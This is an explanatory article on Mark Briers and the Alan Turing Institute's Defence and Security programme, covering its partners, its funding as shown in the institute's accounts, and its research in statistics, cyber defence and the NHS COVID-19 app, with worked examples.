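# Mark Briers and the Alan Turing Institute's Defence and Security programme

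## How the programme began and who Mark Briers is

The Defence and Security programme at the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is a research partnership between the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI) and the branches of government that handle defence, intelligence and cyber security. It began in June 2017 under Mark Briers, a statistician with a long career in defence and security. Tim Watson, a professor of cyber security, took over in January 2022. Much of the programme's work is not public, and outsiders know about its origins mainly from announcements, biographies and a job advert that the partners wrote. These documents are fairly reliable for names and dates but less reliable for motives.

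### The Turing and its first agreement with GCHQ

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a joint venture with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. The institute's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022) records that the venture followed an open competition run by EPSRC. The government put in £42 million over five years and each university £5 million, according to a University of Cambridge announcement. Central government therefore supplied a little under two-thirds of the first £67 million. The founders also meant the institute to seek partners in business and other parts of government, so a partnership with an intelligence agency was within the plan from the start.

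Accounts of when the Alan Turing Institute opened differ by a few months. It was constituted and operating by 22 July 2015, and its first director, Andrew Blake of Microsoft Research, was due to arrive in October, but the institute's recruitment profile gives November as the launch. The institute added AI to its remit in 2017 on a government recommendation, according to its profile on The Conversation, *Alan Turing Institute*. In November that year, the University of Manchester's notice *Manchester set to bring data research expertise to The Alan Turing Institute* still described it as the "national institute for data science".

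GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, intercepts and analyses communications and helps protect British networks from attack. On 4 August 2015, less than two weeks after the Turing came into being, GCHQ and the Turing announced an agreement in principle to work with each other and with the wider national security community. In a statement the next day, GCHQ (2015) said the work would cover joint teaching and research on data analysis methods that people could use in "open access and commercial environments".

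That wording limits less than it seems to, because it describes where people might use a method but not who might use it. A technique for finding patterns in open data will often find them in secret data too, and remarks from both sides at the time suggested uses beyond commerce. ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* quoted Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, who called GCHQ a partner of the institute. He expected GCHQ's researchers and their colleagues from national security and defence to work there with the best in the field and share their own techniques. Howard Covington, the Turing's chair, spoke of joint research "across a broad spectrum of possible applications". He also said that CESG, then GCHQ's information security arm, would advise the Turing on the institute's own policies for data and information risk.

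GCHQ therefore had partner status before the institute had a director in post or any research under way. It is much harder to establish what the partnership involved over the next two years. An agreement in principle need not commit anyone to a budget or a project. The University of Cambridge's list of the Turing's first deals gave a figure of £10 million for the support from Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering charity, but no figure for GCHQ's.

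### The launch of June 2017

Scientists from the Ministry of Defence (MOD) were already working with the Turing a month before the programme's launch, when there was not yet a formal partnership. *Introducing The Alan Turing Institute*, a set of slides from early 2018 by Alan Wilson, then the Turing's chief executive, quotes a member of staff at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) on a Data Study Group held on 22–26 May 2017. Data Study Groups are week-long Turing events at which researchers work on data problems that outside organisations set. The Dstl employee ranked the week among their best experiences with external suppliers in eight years at the MOD, though a testimonial on a promotional slide is weak evidence of quality.

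The Turing announced that partnership on 28 June 2017. Research Professional News reported that the institute would collaborate with GCHQ and the MOD on data-science research, and that Dstl and Joint Forces Command would also take part. The institute had appointed Briers strategic programme director for defence and security, to lead both the research and the collaboration.

The MOD is the government department that sets defence policy and runs the armed forces. Dstl, its research agency, supports the UK's defence and security around the clock and around the world, according to its *Annual Report 2017-18* (2018). Joint Forces Command ran the capabilities that the army, navy and air force share, such as defence intelligence and military medicine; the MOD renamed it Strategic Command in 2019. The partners therefore included intelligence collectors, defence scientists and people who would use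 the results on operations.

The programme was to focus on data-science methods and techniques. The other areas of joint interest were intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, and data privacy and trust. These labels could cover a large part of applied statistics and computer science, and they give almost no indication of which military or intelligence problems the partners had in mind. AI is not named among them, although 2017 was the year the Turing took it on. Research Professional News' short report also doesn't mention the 2015 limit to open-access and commercial settings. The omission doesn't prove that the partners had dropped the limit, but such a limit would have been odd for a programme with the MOD as a full partner.

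The programme's research directions had changed by the summer of 2021. The Alan Turing Institute's *Programme Director, Defence & Security* (2021), an advert for the post Briers had held since the launch, lists them as understanding data, global good, decision support, and "cyber, privacy, trust & identity". Cyber security, privacy and trust were also on the 2017 list. Decision support was new. It means helping people in government choose what to do, and comes closer to naming a use than anything on the 2017 list.

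The public list of partners in 2017 was also incomplete. MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had worked with the Turing since that year as part of the same programme, but the two organisations did not disclose this until mid-2021 at the earliest, in a joint announcement that The Stack covered. The Stack presumed that the work began when the programme was founded, which fits the year but is an inference. The launch announcement gave the impression that GCHQ was the only intelligence agency involved, and nothing official corrected this for about four years.

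The government confirmed the acknowledged partners in February 2018, when Dstl's *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges*, a news story on the government's website, described Dstl, GCHQ and the Turing as working in partnership on "a number of defence challenges". At about the same time, Wilson's slides listed "Manage security in an insecure world" among eight challenges for the whole institute, alongside health care, engineering and the economy. In under three years, security had gone from an agreement in principle to one of the Turing's main lines of work.

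### Mark Briers

Briers came to the Turing after more than 16 years in the defence and security sector, according to his biography in the University of Exeter's *Defence & Security at Turing* (2019), a notice for a seminar he gave in July 2019. Counting back from 2017, he must have started by about 2001. The biography also says that he had directed research programmes in statistical data analysis and led large teams, but it names no employer. In a later interview for DataIQ's *The most influential people in data and AI*, Briers mentioned work in "technologically-advanced government departments", alongside academia and industry, but did not identify the departments.

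He completed a PhD at Cambridge in 2007, so his doctoral research apparently overlapped with his defence career. An industrial fellowship from the Royal Commission for the Exhibition of 1851, an educational charity, also suggests this. In his thesis he developed sequential Monte Carlo methods, a family of techniques for tracking something that changes over time and cannot be observed directly.

Suppose that a boat is moving along a channel in fog and a sensor gives a rough reading of its position every minute. The analyst needs a model of how the boat moves between readings and a model of how far the readings tend to stray from the truth. The computer starts with a large number of guesses about the boat's position, which statisticians call particles. When a new reading is due, it moves every guess forward according to the first model, with some random variation. Once the reading arrives,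 it gives each guess a weight in proportion to how probable that reading would be if the guess were right. If the guesses start out equal, y is the reading and x_i is the i-th guess, the weight is

w_i = p(y | x_i) / Σ_j p(y | x_j),

where the sum runs over all the guesses, so that the weights add up to one. The computer then draws a fresh set of guesses in which the heavily weighted ones tend to appear several times and the improbable ones mostly vanish, and the cycle repeats.

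For example, suppose there are four guesses, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 km along the channel, and a reading of 4.5 km from a sensor whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 km. The weights are roughly 0.04, 0.70, 0.26 and 0.002, and the weighted average is about 4.5 km. Real applications use thousands of guesses or more. The spread of the weighted guesses also measures the estimate's uncertainty, and the method works with irregular motion and errors that simpler formulas can't handle.

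Briers's thesis dealt with two versions of the problem, filtering and smoothing. Filtering estimates where the boat is now from the readings so far. Smoothing uses later readings to re-estimate where the boat was at earlier moments. Smoothing is harder because repeated redrawing leaves very few distinct guesses about the distant past. Tracking ships and aircraft is a textbook use of these methods, so they are a natural subject for someone in defence research, though his biographies do not mention which problems he applied them to.

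While at the Turing, Briers held several outside posts. He was an honorary senior lecturer at Imperial College London, where he taught statistical methods for very large data sets and researched statistics for cyber security. He sat on the council of the Royal Statistical Society and was a co-investigator on an EPSRC grant for statistical inference in engineering and security. More importantly for the programme's standing, he co-chaired the Institute Programme Committee, which steered the Turing's scientific direction and research strategy, according to CogX's conference biography *Mark Briers*. This gave the head of the programme that worked with the intelligence agencies a say in the direction of the whole institute, though how he used it is not on record.

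In May 2019, the Turing and Cranfield University, a postgraduate university that teaches for the MOD, jointly appointed Briers professor of cyber security (Jacob, 2019). FE News' *Cranfield joins forces with The Alan Turing Institute* described a post split between the Turing's London headquarters and Cranfield's secure site at Shrivenham, intended to align the two organisations' research and teaching on AI for defence, security and cyber security. Mark Richardson, who ran defence and security at Cranfield, justified the post by citing a shortage of data-science and AI skills in all sectors, including defence. The chair gave Briers a role in military education as well as in research.

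During the pandemic he was also lead scientist on the NHS COVID-19 app, which warned people who had been near someone infected. The app estimated the distance between two phones from the strength of their Bluetooth signals, another case of inferring a hidden quantity from noisy readings. *Enterprise Operations*, a staff page from his present employer, EIT, credits the app with preventing around 1 million cases, 44,000 hospitalisations and 9,600 deaths in its first year, but does not explain the basis for those figures. He probably did this work while still at the Turing, since the app came out in September 2020.

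None of these biographies gives the date he left. The Turing advertised for a programme director with a closing date of 11 July 2021, but the advert does not name the outgoing director, and an employer can advertise a post well before its holder leaves. The advert requires a current DV (developed vetting) clearance, which the UK government demands for regular access to its most secret material, and Briers probably needed one too. His successor, Watson, who directed the Cyber Security Centre at Loughborough University, joined as programme director in January 2022, according to both the university's *Loughborough Professor of Cyber Security appointed* and the Alan Turing Institute, so Briers had left by then. He most likely left between the summer of 2021 and that January, after four to four and a half years in charge.

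He then joined Royal Mail, the postal company, as chief data and analytics officer, and held that post when DataIQ interviewed him for its 2022 list. By then he was an honorary fellow of the Turing. He also led the introduction of AI across the telecoms company BT, apparently after Royal Mail, since *BT Peoplewatch* (Purnell, 2024), a May 2024 report on changes in BT's data and AI leadership, lists him among the people concerned. Briers is now vice-president of research alliances for AI and robotics at the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT), a research organisation in Oxford, where he manages partnerships with universities and industry.

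## How the partnership with government worked and was paid for

In October 2018 a member of the public asked the Ministry of Defence (MOD) whether it used algorithms, machine learning or AI, and what risk assessments it had done beforehand. The MOD's reply the next month, under the Freedom of Information Act, listed among other initiatives a partnership that it and GCHQ had signed with the Turing (Ministry of Defence, 2018). The partners were doing applied research, training MOD and GCHQ staff, and using the Turing to raise awareness of what these technologies can do. The letter has no figures for people, courses, projects or money, but it describes the arrangement more plainly than the launch announcement does.

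The Turing was one of several routes the MOD was trying at the time. The same letter mentions a Royal Navy centre for data science and AI, innovation competitions, a public contest on the website Kaggle and a new AI laboratory at Dstl.

### Research, training and placements

For applied research, the government supplied problems, money and knowledge of its field, and may also have supplied data. In 2021 the Turing counted Dstl, GCHQ and the MOD together as one of its five strategic partners, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* says all five gave researchers access to data for testing their methods. It is unclear what this meant in GCHQ's case, but few university researchers hold the clearance to see its secret material, so much of the data was probably public, artificial or of low sensitivity.

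The partners got methods and software in return. Some of this was openly available. In February 2022, for example, a Turing team won a contest in defending a simulated computer network, set by an international defence science body, and then released its code. The Alan Turing Institute's next annual report included a comment from a Dstl data scientist welcoming the result. Other work went directly to the partners. The programme's Applied Research Centre took on problems that needed a quick answer and gave the partners code and rough prototypes that showed an idea was feasible. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) reported that the centre's funding had been extended for three years, which suggests that the funder was satisfied, although the Turing named neither the funder nor the sum.

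Training had been part of GCHQ's agreement with the Turing since 2015. By 2018 it included formal courses for MOD and GCHQ staff, but the MOD's letter doesn't give the subjects or the number of people who took them. If the courses worked, they enabled officials and service personnel to use data science themselves, or at least to judge other people's use of it.

The placements are harder to interpret. The MOD described the courses and "the placement of research fellows within the Turing environment" as two ways of training its own and GCHQ's staff. The most natural reading is that the fellows were government employees who spent time at the Turing and took what they learned back to their jobs. But "research fellow" is usually an academic title, so the phrase could also cover researchers whom the partners paid to work at the institute, and the programme may well have had both. Civil servants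 on placement mainly bring knowledge into government, while academics in those posts mainly bring government problems into research.

According to the letter, the MOD's data scientists had to complete an ethics workbook and a privacy impact assessment early in any project, to check that they could lawfully use the data and that the analysis would intrude on people as little as possible. The MOD didn't say whether Turing researchers had to do the same when they worked on its problems.

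### Data Study Groups and university teams

Outsiders can most easily follow a problem from an agency to researchers, and part of the way back, through the Data Study Groups. In February 2018, for example, Dstl contributed a project on whether machine learning could find vulnerabilities in software code, meaning mistakes that make a program less resilient or that a hacker could exploit. Dstl also sent staff to give technical support during the week. Around 70 researchers from universities across the UK took part, with backgrounds in machine learning and computer science.

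That number probably covers the whole event. A Data Study Group usually works on several problems at once, and one in December 2022 had about 50 participants and four challenges, so Dstl's own team may have had one or two dozen people. The question suited the format because researchers can study flaws in code without seeing anything secret, and plenty of flawed code is freely available. Dstl did not disclose what data it supplied.

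The results then went back to Dstl, which expected to apply them "in real world situations" and to learn where it needed more work from the Turing. The second use may have been more realistic, because a week is long enough to try several approaches and drop the hopeless ones but rarely long enough to build a tool that an agency could rely on. Dstl's technical lead, Glen Hart, likened the event to a hackathon and praised the range of approaches. Dstl does not appear to have publicly reported what became of the results.

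A Data Study Group could lead to something that an agency put to use, as an example from outside defence shows. Cefas, the government's marine science agency, brought one the task of identifying plankton species in images of ocean samples. By 2022 Cefas was testing the resulting algorithm on its research ship, according to the Turing's annual report for that year. Work on Dstl's problem may have gone just as far without being made public, since a defence agency has reasons not to disclose which weaknesses it can find in software.

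Some Data Study Groups used sensitive data, and the Turing's engineers had been building "data safe havens", secure workspaces on remote computers, for this purpose since 2018. The organisation that owns the data and the people who will use it set out their security needs, the researchers choose one of five levels, and the software builds a workspace to match. By 2021 the Turing was using the havens routinely in Data Study Groups. It did not disclose whether any defence partner had put data into one.

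It is less clear how a university team could get longer work from the programme. The University of Exeter advertised a talk Briers gave there in July 2019 as covering the programme's partners, its current research and "ways to get involved", with coffee and networking afterwards. Personal contact of this sort was evidently one way to get involved. It is uncertain whether the programme also ran open competitions for university teams, with published terms and awards.

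The Alan Turing Institute's Enrichment scheme lets doctoral students from other universities spend time at the institute, typically nine to twelve months in the scheme's earlier years. The *Enrichment scheme focus research areas appendix* (2023) offers only "high level areas of activity" for defence and security, citing the nature of the research. Applicants had to commit to the programme before they could learn much about the problem they would work on. This was nearly two years after Briers had left, but applicants must have faced the same difficulty in his time.

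### The partners

The list of British government partners had settled by October 2021. An advert for a "theme lead" in the programme, circulated by the Cambridge data science centre C2D3 as *The Alan Turing Institute*, lists GCHQ, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and, within the MOD, Dstl and Defence Digital. The NCSC is the part of GCHQ that advises the public and industry on cyber security. Defence Digital, which runs the MOD's information technology, sat within the renamed Joint Forces Command, so its listing probably reflects a reorganisation more than a new partner.

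MI5 is missing from that advert. MI5 and the Turing made their partnership public in August 2022, according to the institute's report for that year. If The Stack's start date of 2017 is right, that was about five years into the work and after Briers had left. The Turing said the disclosure would allow closer working and help MI5's use of AI keep pace with threats to national security.

The Turing's later descriptions leave the dates unclear. In September 2024 the Alan Turing Institute (2024) described a strategic partnership with GCHQ, Dstl, the MOD "and more recently MI5". That wording fits the year of the announcement much better than a start in 2017. MI5 may have begun with a small or informal role and become a full partner later. Either way, other partners may also have gone unnamed.

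The programme also had a foreign partner, DSO National Laboratories, which is Singapore's national defence research agency. In the year to March 2021, DSO signed a memorandum of understanding with the Turing, under which its researchers and the programme's would work together on ways to analyse complex data in the areas of misinformation, terrorism and humanitarian aid. A year later this had become a strategic partnership, and DSO was investing £3 million over three years. The partnership grew out of an agreement made under Briers, although much of the spending must have come after he left. DSO's contribution is public, unlike those of the British agencies.

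In 2021–22 the programme began writing policy papers with the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. This work was a collaboration between researchers, and no agency set the problem.

### The Home Office

There is no good evidence that the Home Office was a member of the partnership, although its responsibility for policing, borders and counter-terrorism would have made it an obvious one. Research Professional News' *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership* (2017) doesn't list it among the launch partners, and the 2021 advert doesn't mention it. MI5 works under the authority of the Home Secretary but is not part of the Home Office, so its involvement doesn't make the department a partner.

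The Home Office did work with the Turing in other ways. In 2018 the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) awarded £39.3 million for the research that became AI for Science and Government, a separate Turing programme. The University of Oxford's *New data science and AI research project after £48 million government funding* lists the Home Office as one of three departments giving policy support. It also says the Turing's researchers were expected to work with the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice on some of the challenges. One strand concerned criminal justice, including technical tools and ethical foundations for preventing crime. This is close to security work, but the programme's funding, purpose and departments differed from those of the defence partnership.

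A more recent link concerns deepfakes, which are fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. The government case study *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published in February 2026, describes an evaluation framework that the Home Office launched with the Turing, three other departments and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a government unit that brings in outside expertise. Experts from government, universities and technology companies test detection tools on realistic cases of impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images to find out where they work and fail. The government wants to use the results to set standards for industry, but the evaluation was unfinished when the case study appeared.

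The case study names the Turing but none of its programmes, so the evaluation might have involved defence and security staff, or the institute's online safety researchers, who had worked with other departments on harmful content. The evaluation also began long after Briers had left. The evidence indicates that the Home Office worked with the Turing in 2018 and again by 2026, but neither case shows that it was a partner in the programme.

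### The money

Neither the Turing nor its government partners appear to have published a budget for the programme. The best substitute is in the notes to the Turing's accounts. The programme's fund ran through Turing Innovations Limited, a trading company that the Turing wholly owns. Charities often put contract work into such a company and collect its profits as a donation, which is tax-efficient. Because of this arrangement, the Turing's list of grants has no line for GCHQ.

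In its 2020–21 report, the Alan Turing Institute gave the previous year's figures for a fund called "GCHQ – Defence and Security". For the next two years, the accounts show only totals for the whole company.

| Year to 31 March | What the figures cover | Income | Spending | Passed to the Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "GCHQ – Defence and Security" fund | £2,144,408 | £1,293,506 | £377,177 |
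| 2021 | Whole trading company | £2,862,216 | £2,850,477 | £875,613 |
| 2022 | Whole trading company | £2,699,284 | £2,247,193 | £36,450 |

The fund started the 2019–20 year with a balance of £432,784, so it had received money before then. Its income that year was about 6% of the Turing's total of £36.0 million. Among the strategic partners, only Lloyd's Register Foundation brought in more, at £2.8 million.

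GCHQ may not have paid all of this, although the fund's name suggests it did. It could have held the contract on behalf of several partners, with the MOD reimbursing it. Neither set of accounts lists a separate fund for the MOD or Dstl, but both list a general fund for smaller research grants, some from government departments, which could have included defence money. DSO's £3 million is equally hard to trace, since the 2021–22 list of restricted funds doesn't name it.

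The figures for the later two years are a less precise guide. The Turing stated in both reports that the defence and security fund operated out of the company, but the company also had other interests. In January 2021, for example, it took a small stake in Quaisr, a start-up that builds computer simulations of physical equipment. But defence and security was the only research programme that the notes linked to the company, and it probably accounted for most of the company's income.

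The accounts show that the Turing charged the company £483,073 for staff and other costs in 2019–20, and a little over £1 million in each of the next two years. These charges were 37% of the company's spending in the first two years and half of it in the third. The notes don't break down the rest, though payments to universities are a reasonable guess. The company also passed about £1.3 million in surpluses to the Turing over the three years, so the defence work probably helped to support the rest of the institute. The programme must also have relied on some of the rent, management, legal work and computing that EPSRC's core grant covers for the whole institute, so a full account of its cost would have to include a share of these.

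The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lists the Turing's income from government contracts in its *Financial history* of the institute as £2.86 million in 2020–21, £2.67 million in 2021–22, £5.63 million in 2022–23, £9.02 million in 2023–24 and £12.94 million in 2024–25. These figures are for the whole institute and are not the programme's budget. The 2020–21 figure equals the trading company's income for that year to the nearest £10,000, and the 2021–22 figure is just below the company's income for that year. This income therefore probably came mostly from defence and security contracts in Briers's last years.

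That doesn't hold for the later years, because the line covers contracts with any part of government. By 2022–23 the Turing was also doing commissioned work for bodies such as Active Travel England, which wanted software for planning walking and cycling routes. New defence research centres opened in the same year, so some of the growth was probably defence work, but the total isn't enough to tell how much. It also leaves out grants, which brought in another £24.16 million from government in 2024–25. Income is also a poor measure of a budget. In 2019–20, for example, the GCHQ fund took in about £850,000 more than it spent.

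An independent panel examined the Turing in 2023, and its findings appear in the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) from EPSRC, the institute's main funder. The panel found that financial oversight was not good enough to give assurance about how the Turing spent all its public funding. It also found that nobody had defined how the institute should carry out work for government. Both criticisms concerned the institute as a whole, and the panel did not single out the defence contracts.

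## What the programme researched

Outsiders can learn more about the programme's research than about its budget, because university researchers publish their results and usually acknowledge their funders. The published work is probably not typical, since the partners had good reasons to keep their most sensitive problems out of journals. In October 2021 the Alan Turing Institute listed the programme's research directions as data science fundamentals, decision support, cyber security and privacy technology. The public evidence is strongest for cyber security and weakest for privacy.

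### Data science fundamentals

The University of Exeter advertised a talk Briers gave there in July 2019 with three examples of the programme's current research: security in the cloud, Arabic sentiment analysis and scalable Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC is a way of working out which values of unknown quantities fit the data. The computer starts with one set of values, proposes a small random change, and accepts or rejects it depending on how well the new values explain the data. After many steps, it has spent most of its time on the most plausible values. Standard versions go through the whole data set at every step, which is slow with billions of records and impossible if several organisations hold the records and can't pool them.

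*Bayesian Fusion* (2021) deals with separate analyses of this kind. Each organisation produces a probability distribution for the unknown quantity from its own data, and the method multiplies these distributions together. If two agencies' distributions are bell curves, one centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other on 14 with a standard deviation of 2, their product is a bell curve centred on 10.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The multiplication is much harder with irregular distributions. An earlier method could do it without approximation but had practical limits, which *Bayesian Fusion* addresses with sequential Monte Carlo, the subject of Briers's thesis. The paper has no confirmed link to the programme, so it is only a guide to what "scalable MCMC" involved.

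### Decision support

One of the programme's first projects tried to anticipate which populated areas were at risk of conflict. Wilson presented it in early 2018 as his work with Weisi Guo of the University of Warwick. They treated cities as points in a network of interacting communities and found that high "centrality" corresponded to conflict. One common measure of centrality counts the shortest routes that pass through a place. If five towns lie along a road, the middle town is on four of the routes between other towns, its two neighbours are on three each, and the end towns are on none.

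The idea is plausible, since armies and traders need to pass through junctions. But well-connected cities also tend to be large, and large cities have more people who could fight and more journalists to report the fighting. A useful forecast would have to predict conflict better than a list of big cities does, and indicate when fighting might start. Wilson's slides included no accuracy figure.

The programme also supported Guo and Wilson through a project called Global Urban Analytics for Resilient Defence, or GUARD. In *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019), they and their colleagues tested a computer simulation of how ancient empires grew and fought, starting from a model by the researcher Peter Turchin. Ancient history is useful for defence research because it includes many wars with known outcomes and none of the information is secret. A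 model that can't reproduce past conflicts shouldn't be trusted much to predict future ones. The team published its code and data, so this is one of the easiest parts of the programme for outsiders to check.

Dstl brought a more direct military question to the Turing's first Reinforcement Learning Study Group in February and March 2021. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to increase a reward. Over three weeks, 19 participants explored ways to train such software to play competitive virtual games, and the institute expected the results to help Dstl plan campaigns. Success in games would be only a first step, however, because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

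The report *Climate aware and resilient national security*, by Eirini Malliaraki and a multidisciplinary panel, used recent events and expectations about the future to examine how environmental, social and economic pressures combine to cause instability. The panel set out what data and models the UK would need for early warnings of tipping points, but did not build a warning system.

The programme's research probably also included Arabic sentiment analysis, which estimates from a text whether its writer feels positive or negative about something. Arabic is difficult to analyse because its dialects differ from each other and from the formal written language. No paper or result from this work appears to be public. The institute has been more open about similar research for DSO, the Singaporean defence agency. That research included a model to detect online abuse in Singlish, Malay and English.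 Another DSO project extracted locations from social media posts, which the institute said could help to track terrorists.

### Cyber security

In February 2018 Dstl reported on its Data Study Group challenge to find vulnerabilities in code using machine learning, but it did not describe the methods the researchers tried. Researchers elsewhere were working on the same problem. In the US, for example, *Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (Harer, Kim and colleagues, 2018) addressed it for C and C++ programs. The usual approach is to train a model on many short pieces of code already marked as flawed or sound, so that it learns which patterns go with flaws and can score new code.

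The main difficulty is that flaws are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pieces of code are flawed, and that a detector catches 80% of the flaws but raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound pieces. It will flag 80 flawed pieces and 495 sound ones, so only about one alarm in seven is real. The detector could still save an analyst a lot of work, because they would find most of the flaws by checking 575 pieces instead of 10,000.

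Dstl's other problems for Data Study Groups extended beyond computing. Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, lists a final report from February 2021 on a detector for anthrax and nerve agents.

Anomaly detection aims to catch attackers who are already inside a network by looking for unusual behaviour. *A Review of Topological Data Analysis for Cybersecurity* (2022), which acknowledges the programme's support, covers methods that analyse the shape of data. In the simplest case, the computer treats each record as a point and joins points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. With points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, the first three join at a distance of 1, but the last stays separate until the distance reaches 8. A point that stays separate for so long may be worth investigating.

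A longer-established approach uses probabilities to find compromised computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US publicly released a well-known data set of 58 days of login records from its own network of about 18,000 computers. The records include a simulated attack launched from four compromised computers, and the task is to identify those four. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015), which predates the programme, scores each computer by how surprising its new connections are.

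Suppose 90% of new connections on a small network go to a file server, 6% to a printer and 4% to a payroll machine. The p-value of a connection is the probability of its destination plus the probabilities of all less likely destinations. The mid-p-value is calculated the same way, but counts only half the probability of the connection's own destination.

| Destination | Share of new connections | Ordinary p-value | Mid-p-value |
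|---|---|---|---|
| File server | 90% | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Printer | 6% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Payroll machine | 4% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Fisher's method, a standard statistical technique, then combines the values for each computer. For three connections, if P is the product of the values and L = −ln P, the combined value is

P × (1 + L + L²/2).

A computer that connects to the file server three times gets a combined value of 0.73, which is unremarkable. A computer that connects once to each machine has P = 0.55 × 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.00077 and a combined value of 0.026, which is more suspicious. With ordinary p-values, the second computer would get 0.087, because routine connections have the highest possible value and weaken the evidence from unusual ones. The formula is only approximate for mid-p-values, so *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* uses a mathematical bound instead.

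Even a value of 0.026 is weak evidence on a large network. If the formula held exactly, about 470 of 18,000 uncompromised computers would score that low by chance, so analysts rank the computers and investigate the most suspicious first. On the Los Alamos data, Fisher's method failed completely with ordinary p-values. With mid-p-values it ranked one of the compromised computers second, but the other three came 384th, 550th and 1,079th. An analyst who checked 50 computers a day would find the first on the first day and the last on the 22nd. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) compares two later models on the same attack, though it has no confirmed link to the programme either.

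Attackers stayed inside compromised networks for an average of 24 days in 2020, according to an estimate quoted by the Alan Turing Institute. Software that responds automatically might shorten this time. In February 2022, a Turing team including Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks won a contest with three reinforcement learning agents that defended a simulated network against two attackers. The agents could remove an attacker, stop a malicious process or set up decoy machines. Watson had taken over the programme a month earlier, so the work may have begun under Briers.

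This line of research continued with *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), which acknowledges the programme's support and GCHQ's funding. In *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems* (2024), Kolicic, Caron and colleagues worked on models that people can inspect and that estimate their own uncertainty, with funding from Dstl and the programme's partners. The NCSC and Dstl then funded *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), which still tests its agents in abstract simulations and treats better evaluation as a prerequisite for using them on real networks. The published research had not yet produced a defence that was ready for organisations to use.

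### Privacy technology

"Security in the cloud", the remaining topic from the Exeter talk, may refer to the work behind the Turing's data safe havens. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (2019) is about how researchers can analyse sensitive data on remote computers. Strict controls protect the data but slow research, so the design has to balance security and productivity. The paper thanks Briers for discussions and comments, and Data Study Group participants for testing the system. Microsoft donated computing time worth $5 million. The paper names an EPSRC grant but no money from the defence partners, so the programme's known contribution is advice from Briers, its director.

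The Turing also worked on the privacy and security of national digital identity systems, with funding from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. This work would have suited the programme, but the institute's annual report does not link the two.

### How the NHS COVID-19 app judged risk

The programme had an acknowledged part in the NHS COVID-19 app, which was pandemic work for the Department of Health and Social Care and had no defence purpose. The institute listed defence and security among the app's "related programmes and teams", along with health and medical sciences and its research engineers. Briers was the app's lead scientist and wrote papers on it with Chris Holmes, who directed the Turing's health programme. There is no public evidence that GCHQ or the MOD commissioned or paid for this work.

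In May 2020, Briers, Charalambides and Holmes (2020), in *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app*, explained how the first version scored contacts. Phones used Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record other phones nearby. If a user reported symptoms, the app uploaded that person's recent contacts to a central database, which calculated a score for each one:

risk = minutes × min(1, 1/d²) × exp(−½((t + 0.3)/2.75)²).

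Here d is the distance in metres, and t is the number of days from the start of symptoms to the contact, which is negative if the contact came first. Risk rises in proportion to the length of the contact and falls with the square of distance beyond one metre. The last factor is highest around the day symptoms begin. The full formula also had a factor for the infected person's characteristics, which the team had set to 1 for the time being, and another for circumstances such as being indoors. The system added up the scores from all of a user's risky contacts and sent a warning if the total reached 1.83.

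That threshold corresponds to 15 minutes at two metres, three days after symptoms began (15 × ¼ × 0.487 ≈ 1.83). But on the day symptoms began, less than two minutes at one metre was enough to trigger a warning.

Briers and colleagues acknowledged that a score of 4 had no clear meaning and that they had no natural way to adjust the formula as data came in. They proposed treating the chance of infection as 1 − ν^r, where r is the score and ν is a number between 0 and 1 to be estimated from real infections. If ν were 0.95, for example, a score of 1.83 would mean a 9% chance of infection and double that score would mean 17%.

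The version released across England and Wales on 24 September 2020 used a decentralised model, according to *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*. It ran on Google and Apple's exposure notification system, which kept the basic logic. *Risk score learning for COVID-19 contact tracing apps* (2021) explains that the system multiplies duration by a weight for signal loss and a weight for infectiousness. It sorts signal loss into four bands and does not calculate a distance.

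Bluetooth signal strength is a poor guide to distance. In open space, doubling the distance between two phones weakens the signal by about 6 decibels. If a bag or a body weakens it by the same amount, a phone one metre away appears to be two metres away, and the risk score falls to a quarter of what it should be. The type of phone, its orientation and reflections from nearby surfaces also change the signal. *Inferring proximity from Bluetooth Low Energy RSSI with Unscented Kalman Smoothers* (Lovett, Briers and colleagues, 2020) showed that readings varied greatly even between phones at a fixed distance.

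The team used the whole sequence of readings, since people's positions change gradually. They applied an unscented Kalman smoother, which works on the same principle as the particle methods in Briers's thesis but uses a few carefully chosen guesses instead of thousands of random ones. It produces a range of plausible distances for each moment and can fill in gaps between readings. To link signal to distance, the team tried models that learned from test data and a model that represented the sources of error directly, using calibration figures for 27 types of phone.

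The researchers tested these on 45 encounters from an American data set. In 26 of them, people were told to stay within six feet of each other for 15 minutes, and in the other 19 to stay at least ten feet apart. The best smoother ranked a random close encounter above a random distant one with a probability of 0.823. A simpler method that treated each reading separately did so with a probability of 0.5, no better than chance.

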